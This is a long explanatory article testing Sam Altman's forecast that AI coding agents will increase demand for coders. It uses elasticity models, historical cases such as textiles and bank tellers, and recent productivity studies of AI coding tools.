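# Sam Altman's forecast that AI will make coders busier, not replace them

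## What Altman said, and what he had said before

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In an October 2026 interview with Matthew Berman, a podcaster who covers artificial intelligence (AI), Altman argued that AI will increase demand for software and for the people who make it, so coders will be busier rather than out of work. He also said that AI could help find a potential treatment for a major disease within two years.

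A coder is anyone paid mainly to make software, whether their job title is programmer, developer or software engineer. Many people expect AI to shrink this group. AI systems now write much of the code that companies used to pay people for, so a company with a fixed amount of code to produce needs fewer coders. Altman argues that the amount isn't fixed. If code gets cheaper, customers may want much more of it, and people may do enough of the extra work that coders end up busier than before.

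The argument can fail at several points. Customers may not want that much more software. Even if they do, AI may do the new work as easily as the old, or people in other occupations may use AI to make the software themselves.

### The interview with Berman

EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years*, published on October 22, 2026, covers the conversation's discussion of science but not of coders. According to the article, Altman hopes AI will find a candidate treatment for a major disease within about two years. He based this on AI's progress with difficult mathematics problems, and he expects similar methods to help researchers in biology, materials science and energy. He said future models might also identify new materials, given enough computing power and real-world data.

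Mathematics is a favorable case to extrapolate from because a computer can check a proof in full, whereas nobody knows whether a molecule helps sick people until they have taken it. Altman acknowledged much of this, telling Berman that testing and review by the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator, would take time. He thought the process after discovery could be improved without giving up the protection that safety tests provide.

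So the forecast is more modest than a cure in two years. Altman's words, as EconoTimes reported them, commit him only to the finding of a drug candidate, which is a molecule that researchers have chosen for testing in people after laboratory and animal work. A potential treatment, in the stricter sense, already has some evidence that it may work, though no regulator has approved it.

He made the same distinction in December. In remarks that appear in EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress*, he said AI might help scientists achieve in a year what would otherwise take a century or even a millennium, but that computing power and institutions would limit the gains. A drug candidate that AI found within weeks would still face trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval. In August, a diary column in a British weekly, The New World's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down...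 OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2026), accused him of an apparent U-turn on how soon AI would deliver world-changing health breakthroughs.

Altman made a similar argument to Berman about mathematicians, suggesting that they could spend more of their time interpreting machine-generated results and turning them into proofs people can understand. People would also still help decide which findings matter. On this view, machines take over much of the production in both occupations, and people do the work that remains.

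### What OpenAI sells to coders

Altman has a commercial interest in the forecast because OpenAI sells a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs, tests and changes code over many steps with little human input. If a coder asks one to fix a fault in an online shop's checkout page, the agent searches the shop's files for the likely cause, edits the code and runs the tests. If a test fails, it reads the error message and tries again. The coder then reviews the finished change. Earlier AI assistants mostly suggested the next few lines of code, and the coder did the rest.

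OpenAI's coding agent is Codex, and a leading rival is Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic. By mid-2026, more than five million people were using Codex every week, and usage had grown sixfold since January, according to *Codex技术大佬亲自揭秘* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of a podcast interview with Andrew Ambrosino, who leads product and engineering for Codex. Ambrosino also said that about 90% of OpenAI's employees use it each week, including people in marketing, finance and legal.

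In July 2026 Altman told the YouTube channel Relentless that OpenAI had dropped Sora, its video generator, because coding agents mattered more, according to *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026). Six months earlier he had conceded that OpenAI focused too heavily on programming and reasoning when it developed GPT-5, the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn (2026) reported.

This interest could push him either way. Coders use these tools every day and often influence which ones their employers buy, so promising that AI will make them busier helps sales. But some employers will buy a coding agent to spend less on salaries, and a promise that AI will reduce the need for coders would appeal more to them. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* made a similar point about two interviews Altman gave to the news site Axios four days apart in September 2026. In one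 he said the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", and in the other that there had never been a better time to start a company. The Next Web judged that neither claim was false and that OpenAI needs people to believe both.

Altman also has information that few outsiders have, because OpenAI can see how much people use Codex and what they use it for. The usage figures show that coding agents are spreading, which both Altman and his critics already assume, but Codex could grow just as fast while employers were cutting coding jobs.

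### His statements since March 2025

Altman expressed his clearest doubt about the future number of coders in March 2025, in the earliest statement in this record. In *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he told Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, that his "basic assumption" was that "each software engineer will just do much, much more for a while". At some point after that, he said, "maybe we do need less software engineers". In *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview*, jsr6720, a reader who saved the passage, found it hard to believe that the world would need fewer engineers and marked it as a prediction to check later.

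Altman's prediction will be hard to check because he didn't say how long "a while" would last or when the turn would come. A rise in coding jobs through 2027 would fit what he told both Thompson and Berman. A fall in the years after would also fit what he told Thompson, and the two statements differ only over that longer period.

By July 2025, he no longer expressed the doubt in his reported remarks. At a Federal Reserve conference on capital rules for large banks, he said that AI had made programmers "10 times more productive" and that the world wanted "a gigantic amount more software", perhaps 100 or even 1,000 times as much. He added that salaries for programmers in Silicon Valley were rising extremely fast. The quotations appear in *sam altman says world wants 1000x more software*, an article on a little-known website.

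Taken literally, those numbers imply an enormous shortage of coders. If each coder produces ten times as much and the world wants 100 times as much software, it needs ten times as many coders. If it wants 1,000 times as much, it needs 100 times as many. No country could train people that fast, so the figures make more sense as a way of saying that demand is far from its limit. They also describe how much software people would like, and that creates work only when somebody is willing to pay for it.

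Altman later gave a lower productivity figure, telling Axios around April 2026 that current models were "maybe making people twice as productive, or 3 times as productive" as coders. The quotation comes from Smith's *Sam Altman*, an article that its publisher labels as AI-generated, so it deserves some caution. If the quotation is accurate, his estimate fell by more than two-thirds in about nine months, while the models were improving. He may have meant different things, such as the best coders in 2025 and typical ones in 2026. A smaller gain helps his case because AI then replaces less of each coder's work, but it also weakens it, because code that is only two or three times cheaper gives customers less reason to want 100 times as much.

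In January 2026 Altman held a town hall for developers and company founders. Tarre (2026), in *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers*, reported him as saying that coders' role was moving from writing code by hand to directing general models that produce it on demand. Altman said that what it means to be an engineer "is going to super change". According to Wallstreetcn, he expected that writing code would stop being important, that getting a system to achieve a goal would become the core of the job, and that demand for engineers would rise as a result.

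The forecast is easier to satisfy if an engineer is anyone who gets a computer to do something useful. An accountant who builds a billing tool with Codex would then count, and the number of engineers would almost certainly grow. The number of people whose main paid work is making software could still fall. Altman discussed such newcomers again in September, when he told Axios (2026) that AI was bringing the revenge of the "idea guy", the would-be founder with no technical skill.

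On jobs in general, Altman said in late May 2026 that AI would not lead to a global "jobs apocalypse", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026). In July he told Relentless that people would be busier in a world with superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. By late October, the month of the Berman interview, he was emphasizing disruption. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*, reported for Fortune that Altman said AI will upend jobs, though young workers who start businesses could turn the upheaval into an opportunity.

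The May and October remarks are compatible. An economy can lose many jobs and create as many new ones, and coding could grow while other office work shrinks. But coders would then be an exception, so the case that they will get busier has to rest on something particular to software, such as unusually large unmet demand.

Altman has also changed his mind about how fast AI is changing the world. In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that he had misjudged several things, including the inertia that slows AI adoption. 虎嗅's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), an edited translation by the Chinese business site Huxiu, put the admission in its headline, along with the conclusion that AI is not changing the world as fast as he had thought. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* reported a different regret from the same month, that he had made the technology seem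 "scary".

Companies that are slow to reorganize around AI will be slow to dismiss coders, and also slow to commission the new software that is supposed to keep those coders busy. Steady employment for coders over the next year or two could therefore mean that Altman is right about demand, or only that companies have not changed much yet.

Throughout these 19 months, Altman consistently said that each coder will produce more with AI. From July 2025 on, he also spoke of growing demand for software or for the people who make it. His forecast for the number of coders changed, from a possible decline in March 2025 to rising demand in January and October 2026. In none of the later reports does he explain what happened to the decline.

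### Four claims to test

The forecasts to Berman contain at least four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- People and companies will want, and pay for, much more software as AI makes it cheaper. Sales, spending and the number of new programs bear on this.
- Employers will want more coders. The evidence here is employment, job openings and pay, with a fixed definition of who counts as a coder.
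- Each coder will have more work to do. Working hours are the plainest measure, though a coder can also be busier within the same hours by handling more projects.
- AI will help find a potential treatment for a major disease by October 2028. The result depends heavily on whether a new drug candidate is enough or whether the drug must already have shown some benefit in patients.

One of the claims about coders can easily be true while another is false. OpenAI's lawyers and accountants already use Codex, and any software they make with it adds to the total amount of software without adding a coder. A company could also dismiss half its coders and give the rest more projects than they can manage, which would make the remaining coders busier, as Altman forecast, even though there were fewer of them.

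## How cheaper code can create or destroy work for coders

Coders gain work from cheaper code only if the extra software that customers order outweighs the time that AI saves on each program.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) describes both effects, as well as changes in how companies divide tasks among jobs. Those changes mainly affect who gets the work, such as senior coders rather than junior ones. The total amount of work depends on productivity and demand, and a short formula links the two.

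### The basic formula

Let *N* be the hours that people spend coding, *Q* the amount of software they produce, and *a* coder productivity, which is the amount of working software produced per hour of a coder's time. Then:

*N* = *Q* / *a*

If productivity doubles and customers want no more software than before, coding hours halve. If they want three times as much, hours rise by half.

How much more they want depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Two assumptions make the calculation simple. The price of software falls in proportion to productivity, so a tenfold gain cuts the price to a tenth, and the elasticity is the same at every price. When productivity rises by a factor of *a*, customers then buy *a*^*e* times as much software. Each unit takes 1/*a* of the old time, so coding hours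 change by this factor:

*a*^(*e* − 1)

Coders' hours therefore grow only if *e* is greater than 1. If all spending on software pays for coders' time at a fixed wage, coders work more hours only when total spending rises. At an elasticity of exactly 1, when the price falls to a tenth, customers buy ten times as much software, so total spending and coders' hours stay the same.

If productivity rises tenfold and the elasticity is 1.2, customers buy about 16 times as much software and coding hours rise by 58%. With an elasticity of 0.8, they buy about six times as much and hours fall by 37%. Software sales grow severalfold in both cases, so a software boom is weak evidence that coders will have more to do.

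Smaller productivity gains change hours less. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, reports gains of 30%, 50% or more in careful case studies. With a 50% gain, the same two elasticities give about 8% more hours or 8% fewer.

Commentators often call this the Jevons effect, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total use. The resource here is coders' time, so the effect requires an elasticity above 1. People also use the term for growth in software itself, a much weaker claim that requires only an elasticity above zero. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) applies Jevons's idea to software production, arguing that lower costs can justify applications that nobody would have built before. It treats the size of the response as an empirical question that cannot be answered from productivity gains alone.

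The formula also describes a whole market, but a single company can do better than the market by taking customers from its rivals. Raymond and Dillon warn that if companies using AI grow this way, the effect on jobs could be worse across the market than inside those companies.

### When coders' pay is only part of the cost

Software companies pay for sales staff, managers, lawyers and computers as well as coders. Suppose coding labor makes up half the price of software and the other half stays the same. A tenfold gain in coders' productivity would cut coding labor from 50% of the old price to 5%, so the total would fall only to 55%.

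With an elasticity of 1.2, customers now buy roughly twice as much software, but each unit takes a tenth of the coding time, so coding hours fall by about 80%. Hours hold steady only if the elasticity is about 3.85, because a 45% price cut has to produce a tenfold rise in sales.

| Productivity gain | Hours if price falls in proportion (*e* = 1.2) | Hours if coding is half the cost (*e* = 1.2) | Elasticity that keeps hours level if coding is half the cost |
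| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 15% more | 29% fewer | 2.4 |
| 10 times | 58% more | 80% fewer | 3.85 |
| 100 times | 151% more | 98% fewer | 6.7 |

The required elasticity keeps rising because the price can never fall below half its old level, however productive coders become. Later productivity gains barely lower the price, but they keep reducing the hours of coding each program needs.

The one-half share is only an illustration. A company that builds tools for its own staff doesn't have to sell them, so coding is probably a larger share of the cost and the outlook for coders is better. AI may also make selling and managing software cheaper, which would lower the price further. But a seller with few competitors can keep the savings as profit, leaving customers little reason to buy more.

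### How much of the work AI does

Productivity depends on how much of the work is left for people. If AI does a share *f* of the coding and people do the rest at their old speed, then:

*a* = 1 / (1 − *f*)

When AI does half the work, the hours people spend per unit of software fall by half. At 90%, they fall tenfold, and at 99%, a hundredfold. Demand therefore has to grow another tenfold between 90% and 99% to keep coders equally busy. At 100%, no amount of demand creates coding work for people. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) includes the same limit in its theory of demand, under which demand no longer affects employment once machines replace people completely.

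With an elasticity above 1, the simple formula shows coding hours rising as AI's share of the work approaches 100%, then dropping suddenly to zero. In the formula, the price of software falls toward zero, but in reality AI costs money to run. Suppose computing costs 5% of the software's old price and the elasticity is 1.2. When AI does 90% of the work, the price is 15% of its old level and coders' hours are down by only 3%. When AI does 99%, the price is 6% and hours are down by 71%. Coders could therefore stay busy through most of the automation of their work and lose most of their hours near the end.

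The share has to reflect the time people save. If AI writes 90% of the code but checking it takes a fifth as long as writing it would have, people still spend 28% of the hours they used to, and productivity rises about 3.6 times rather than tenfold.

Steele and Cruz (2026) argue in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* that the Jevons effect raises demand for an occupation when customers respond strongly to price and technology cannot easily replace the workers. In their example, a firm produces ten reports from ten units of software and ten units of analysts' time. If software is a poor substitute for analysts, doubling the software's efficiency raises output to 13.3 reports. By their formula, even unlimited software would raise output only to 20, so a firm that wants more has to hire analysts. If software substitutes easily, the same doubling raises output to 14.8 reports, and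 better software can keep raising it without hiring.

A coder who has to approve every change to a bank's payment system is like the analysts who are hard to replace. If the bank lets AI approve the changes too, more demand for payment software no longer means more work for that coder.

### Altman's own figures

Altman's lower estimate at the Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 was that coders would be ten times as productive and make 100 times as much software, which implies ten times the work. If productivity later reached 1,000 times its old level, the same amount of software would take a tenth of the original work. His forecast therefore holds only if demand is large and productivity is limited, and he gave no limit on productivity.

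Altman also predicted that day that coders would make three times as much money, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). If a coder's pay triples while their output rises tenfold, the labor cost of software falls only to 30% of its old level. Customers would buy 100 times as much at that price only if the elasticity were about 3.8, compared with 2 without the raise.

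Altman also suggested that an application costing $100,000 to write in 2020 might cost 10 cents in 2030. Ten cents buys less than four seconds of work from a coder who earns $100 an hour. If coding hours fell a millionfold along with the price, writing 1,000 times as much software would take only a thousandth as many hours as before. Coders could still become busier if customers made the ten-cent applications themselves and coders moved on to far larger systems. The forecast would then depend on demand for those larger systems, which his figures don't show separately.

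AI can meet the unmet demand Altman describes without giving a coder any work, as an example from his own home shows. He wanted his lights and music to work together in a particular way, and an unreleased OpenAI model did almost all of the programming in five minutes, for probably less than a dollar. A year earlier, he said, the job would have taken an expensive programmer 20 or 40 hours.

Still, elasticities of 2 or more are possible, and some industries have had them for decades.

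### Coal

The British economist William Stanley Jevons described the effect now named after him in *The Coal Question* (1865), when he feared that Britain would run out of coal. Better steam engines did more work with each ton of coal, which made steam power cheaper. Industry expanded, and total coal consumption rose. Jevons called the belief that such engines would save coal "wholly a confusion of ideas", in a passage that appears in *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014).

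Software, like steam power, has a very wide range of uses, many of which are profitable only once the cost falls. But even a very efficient steam engine burns some coal, whereas AI can produce some programs without a coder. The coal example also concerns consumption rather than jobs, so it supports the claim about demand for software better than the claim about work for coders.

British coal production peaked in 1913 and had almost disappeared a century later, as Fix (2024) recounts in *A Tour of the Jevons Paradox*. People still wanted energy, but they increasingly got it from other fuels. People could likewise keep wanting more software but get most of it from AI instead of coders. In 1936, the economist John Maynard Keynes already thought Jevons's argument about coal was "over-strained and exaggerated".

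### Cloth, steel and cars

Bessen's study of three American manufacturing industries is a closer test because it follows workers. In his model, as in the basic formula, employment equals demand divided by output per worker. During the 19th century, productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. By those figures, the labor needed to make the cloth more than tripled.

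Later, the jobs disappeared. American makers of cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011. Steel went from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Foreign trade explains part of the decline, especially since the 1990s, but Bessen attributes most of it to technology and changing demand. He estimates that elasticity was far above 1 when each industry was young and close to zero by the end:

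| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

He attributes the change to people valuing some uses of a product more than others. When cloth was expensive, people bought a first set of clothes and little else. As it got cheaper, they bought more clothes, and then things like curtains. Eventually they had nearly all the cloth they wanted, and further price cuts hardly raised sales. Productivity kept growing, so employment fell.

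The model closely fits the history of demand, but long, smooth trends are fairly easy to fit, and Bessen calls the elasticities very rough estimates. The general pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. He proves that, for several common distributions of value across uses, elasticity is above 1 when prices are high enough and below 1 when they are low enough.

In one of these patterns, the exponential distribution, elasticity is proportional to price. Suppose software starts with an elasticity of 3 and its price again falls in proportion to productivity. When productivity has tripled, coders work about 2.5 times their original hours. Their hours then fall, to 1.5 times the original level at a tenfold productivity gain, back to the original level at about a 17-fold gain, and to 80% below it at a hundredfold gain. This resembles the path Altman described to Thompson in March 2025.

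Weaving also shows that jobs can survive extensive automation. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) reports that power looms eliminated 98% of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth during the 19th century. That is a fiftyfold productivity gain in the formula, yet the number of factory weaving jobs increased.

Many of those jobs went to people who had not woven cloth before. Steele and Cruz note that less-skilled loom workers replaced artisan weavers, at half the pay and in harsh conditions. Bessen adds that factory wages stagnated for decades before rising sharply. If the same happened in software, Altman could be right about the number of coders while many of today's coders lost their jobs or took pay cuts.

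Software today resembles cloth in 1810 if many people have uses for it that they cannot yet afford. For example, a small firm may run its stock list on a spreadsheet because a custom program would cost too much. But every extra yard of cloth takes some weaving, while a finished program costs almost nothing to copy. If a price cut brings a million new users to an existing app, its maker may need hardly any more coding. The amount of work for coders therefore depends on how much software is written or changed, which may not increase when sales do.

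The other difference is speed. Textile employment took more than a century to rise and fall, which gave many workers time to retire before the decline. Bessen argues that faster technical change brings faster job growth as long as demand is elastic and people still do part of the work. But rapid price cuts also use up unmet demand sooner, so in 2019 he limited his analysis to the next ten or twenty years. He also expected AI to automate only parts of most jobs over that period, because the AI of the time failed badly at many tasks. Coding agents could not yet complete whole programming tasks on their own.

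### Bank tellers

Economists often use bank tellers to show that automation can leave an occupation intact. Cash machines took over much of the tellers' routine work, but the number of American tellers didn't fall as banks installed the machines. In *Toil and Technology*, Bessen explains that the machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13, while the number of urban branches grew by 43%.

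With 35% fewer tellers in each branch and 43% more branches, the number of urban tellers would fall by about 7%. The figures are rough averages, but they suggest new branches were not the only reason teller jobs held up.

Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, dates the start of the decline in teller jobs to around 2010, when mobile banking began to replace trips to the bank. In 2025, 9% of customers called branches their main way of banking, down from 36% in 2007. Teller employment has dropped by nearly 30% since 2010, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, an official US job profile, counts 339,200 tellers in 2025 and projects a further 13% decline by 2035.

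Schickling, chief economist at the investment company Vanguard, thinks AI is still in its "ATM phase", in which it automates some tasks but leaves the broader organization of work mostly unchanged. That describes early coding assistants better than coding agents. An accountant who gets a working billing tool from an agent doesn't go to a coder, much as a mobile banking customer doesn't go to a branch.

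AI can also remove the need for a product. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* cites Chegg, which sold homework help, and Stack Overflow, a site where coders answered each other's technical questions. Both laid off workers after AI reduced demand for their services. The same could happen to software if people ask an AI agent to book a trip or sort their invoices instead of buying a program that does it. Demand would then shrink at every price, and lower prices might not make up for the loss even if demand is highly elastic.

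Coders, like bank tellers, do several kinds of tasks, so automating one kind can make the others more valuable. Bessen reports that banks came to rely on tellers to build relationships with customers and sell them services. But until mobile banking, each new branch needed people at the counter, whereas a new software project may need nobody whose main job is coding.

### Farming

When people already have most of what they want of a product, rising productivity can shrink the share of workers who make it, as happened in farming. Between the mid-19th century and the early 20th, output per worker in American corn, oats and wheat grew by 2.3% to 2.6% a year, according to figures Bessen cites in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*. In cotton textiles it grew by 3% a year over most of the 19th century. Yet textile employment grew rapidly while farming's share of employment shrank, so productivity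 growth alone doesn't explain farming's decline.

One common explanation is Engel's law, the finding that people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer. A family whose income doubles doesn't eat twice as much. Demand for software has no limit as firm as a person's appetite, because a company can run thousands of programs without anyone looking at them. Consumer apps are closer to food, because people have only so many hours to use them.

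The basic formula leaves out income, and economists disagree about how much that matters. JBizNews' *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason* reports an argument by the economist Alex Imas, who cites research attributing over 75% of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes. As people got richer, they wanted different things, and workers moved from farms to factories and then to services. On this view, cheaper software could make everyone better off while the new spending and jobs go to other sectors.

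Bessen gives prices a larger role within individual industries. From 1810 to 2011, American income per person rose thirtyfold, but output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold, and the price of cloth fell by a similar proportion. Price will probably also matter more than income for coders over the next few years, because AI could cut the cost of some software by more than half in a year or two, while incomes seldom grow by more than a few percent in that time.

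## How much coding time AI saves

In July 2025 Altman said AI made coders ten times more productive, and less than a year later he reportedly said two or three times. Researchers who time coders or count the software they finish have mostly found smaller gains than his later figure. The gains appear to have grown as the tools improved, but they have also become harder to measure.

### METR's trials

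In the best-known experiment, AI made coders slower. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, ran it with the AI tools available from February to June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Sixteen coders completed 246 tasks in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the coders had worked on them for an average of five years. Each coder listed bugs to fix and features to add, about two hours of work apiece, and METR randomly decided whether the coder could use AI for each one. When they could, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

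Tasks took 19% longer when coders could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The coders had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%. Becker and colleagues warned that many of the likely causes of the slowdown were specific to this setting. The tools are also long out of date. The coders' mistake about their own speed still matters because much of the later evidence comes from asking people how much time AI saves them.

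In August 2025, METR (2026) started a second trial with newer tools, including coding agents, covering 57 coders and more than 800 tasks. For the ten coers who had been in the first trial, tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Taking 18% less time means doing about 22% more work per hour, but both intervals include no change.

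METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Many coders no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the trial missed those who expected the most from it. A cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably kept others away. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. Coders who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR concluded that the data gave an unreliable signal and began redesigning the study.

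### From lines of code to finished software

Companies can study far more coders than METR could recruit, but they usually count output instead of timing work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined randomized trials of 4,867 coders at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Those with access to an early assistant that suggested code as they typed completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so gains from about 6% to 46% fit the data.

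*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied the use of Claude Code and Copilot CLI at Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub makes Copilot CLI, from January to April 2026. Coders who used either agent in the first full week of January went on to merge 24% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted to a project) than expected, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The researchers estimated the expected number with a statistical model that used the output of coders who never adopted either tool.

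The gain didn't clearly fade over the four months, and it came on top of any benefit from the older AI tools that Microsoft's coders already had. The researchers didn't assign the agents at random, so the adopters may have had other reasons to produce more. As a check, they applied the same method to a date before the rollout and found no significant effect. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. A bigger concern is that a coder who splits one change into three pull requests triples the count without finishing anything extra.

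Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured finished work as well as code output, using data on 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026. After companies adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, almost the same as at Microsoft. But the number of project-tracker items that companies marked as finished, which they do once the code is in use, didn't rise significantly. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

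This is the strongest evidence that extra code can be held up before it becomes extra software. Chen and Stratton found no sign that the items had become larger, which might have hidden a gain. They trace the problem to code review by colleagues. Reviews took 49% longer and requests for revisions nearly doubled, according to the French article *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*. But the estimates average over whole companies, including coders who never used an agent, so the gain for regular users could exceed 12%.

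In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found larger effects among more than 100,000 coders on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared coders who adopted AI tools with similarly active coders a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a coder and agents that work alone.

| What the researchers counted | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
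| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A release is a packaged version of a program that people can install, so it comes closest to finished software. Seventeen times as many lines of code came with only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages of the work that still depend on people. But releases vary in size, and 30% would be too low an estimate of the growth in finished software if each release now contains more new features. The study also leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

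### Why the estimates disagree

People who estimate their own gains give much higher figures. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in minutes instead of a day, but the dashboard may add little to the project. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

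The choice of tasks can inflate estimates even when nobody relies on memory. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its staff in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long the work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the resulting gains ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. The person with the largest gain usually had more than two agents running at once. METR treats these figures as soft upper limits because people choose Claude Code for tasks it does well and also use it for work they would otherwise skip. In a small sample from one employee, work that would otherwise have been skipped made up about 47% of the estimated hours.

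New projects often show larger gains than old ones. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, traces the widely quoted claim that AI makes coders 55% faster to a single exercise by GitHub's own researchers. In that exercise, 95 coders built a simple web server and had no existing code to work around. Yet METR's second trial included newer and smaller projects, and the new recruits gained less from AI than the veterans did. The confidence intervals for the two groups overlap too much to show whether that difference is real.

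Faulty code can also inflate the figures. If an agent introduces a bug and a coder fixes it next month, the fix may count as another pull request or finished item, although customers have only what they should have had originally. O'Reilly reports data from CircleCI, which runs automatic builds and tests for coders. The number of runs rose by 59%, but for the median team, activity on the main version of the code fell by 7%. The share of builds that succeeded dropped to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. This is consistent with AI producing more code and more of it failing, though a trend across thousands of teams can't isolate the effect of AI.

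There is no standard unit of software that would resolve these disagreements. Shore (2026) points out in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* that features vary in size, and that a team that misses its deadlines may just have set them too optimistically. Researchers can at best count something close to what customers receive and check that its typical size hasn't changed.

### When writing code is a third of the job

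Besides writing code, coders spend time working out what to build, reviewing changes and attending meetings. Suppose writing code takes a third of a 40-hour week, or about 13.3 hours. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, it takes 1.3 hours. The other 26.7 hours don't change, so the same work takes 28 hours instead of 40. That saves 30% of the time, so coders get 1.43 times as much done per hour. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, they would get only 1.5 times as much done per hour.

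The total gain depends on whether coding's share of the week is measured before or after AI. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours a day coding with AI at four times the old speed and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would have taken 16 hours of coding and four of meetings, so the total gain is 2.5 times. But if coding filled half the day before AI, and each piece of code still requires as much discussion, the gain is only 1.6 times.

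A coder can do better by shifting toward work that AI has made cheap. METR (2026) captures this in a formula for the overall gain, *U*:

*U* = [*βg*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1))

Here *β* is the share of time spent on coding before AI, *g* is how many times faster coding has become, and *σ* is how easily more code can substitute for the other work. If coding took a third of the time and is now ten times faster, the gain is 1.43 times when code can't substitute at all, as in the 40-hour example. The gain approaches 2.15 times as *σ* approaches 1, and reaches 4 times when *σ* is 2.

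Demirer and colleagues estimated a value of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at each stage of making software. Their model has more stages than METR's, but in METR's model that value would give a gain of roughly 1.5 times. A tenfold gain in writing speed is therefore compatible with the modest gains in finished software.

### AI's share of the code

Companies often announce what percentage of their code AI writes, but that percentage doesn't measure how much time AI saves. WorkOS, a software company, reports on its blog that Claude Code now writes more than 90% of its own code. Across Anthropic, merged changes per engineer tripled, far less than the tenfold gain that a 90% share might suggest.

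Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave a more extreme example in December 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He completed 259 pull requests in 30 days, and AI wrote every line, though he still had to decide what the changes should do. He added about 40,000 lines and removed 38,000, a net gain of only about 2,000. The line counts don't measure how long the work would have taken him by hand.

AI's share of code can approach 100% even if AI saves no time. In the GitHub study, coders with AI produced about 17 times as many lines as coders without it. Someone who produced that much more but still wrote as many lines by hand as before would have an AI share of about 94%. A low share can be just as uninformative. METR reported in February 2026 that Claude Code authored about 4% of all GitHub commits, but that figure leaves out other tools and any AI-written code that people committed under their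 own names.

### What agents can do unaided

Agents can now work for days without help on some coding projects. In an August 2026 interview in Huxiu's *对话Claude Code之父* (2026), Cherny said Claude had rewritten an entire codebase from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, working from a single prompt. A second rewrite, into Swift, had been running for more than two weeks. He said Anthropic's Opus 5 model could keep going for weeks or months.

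A rewrite suits an agent unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one should do. The agent can run the same tests on both and correct any differences. A new product for a hospital or a bank has no such reference, so someone has to find out what its users need. The 11 days are also how long the software ran, which could be far more or less than the working time a human team would have needed.

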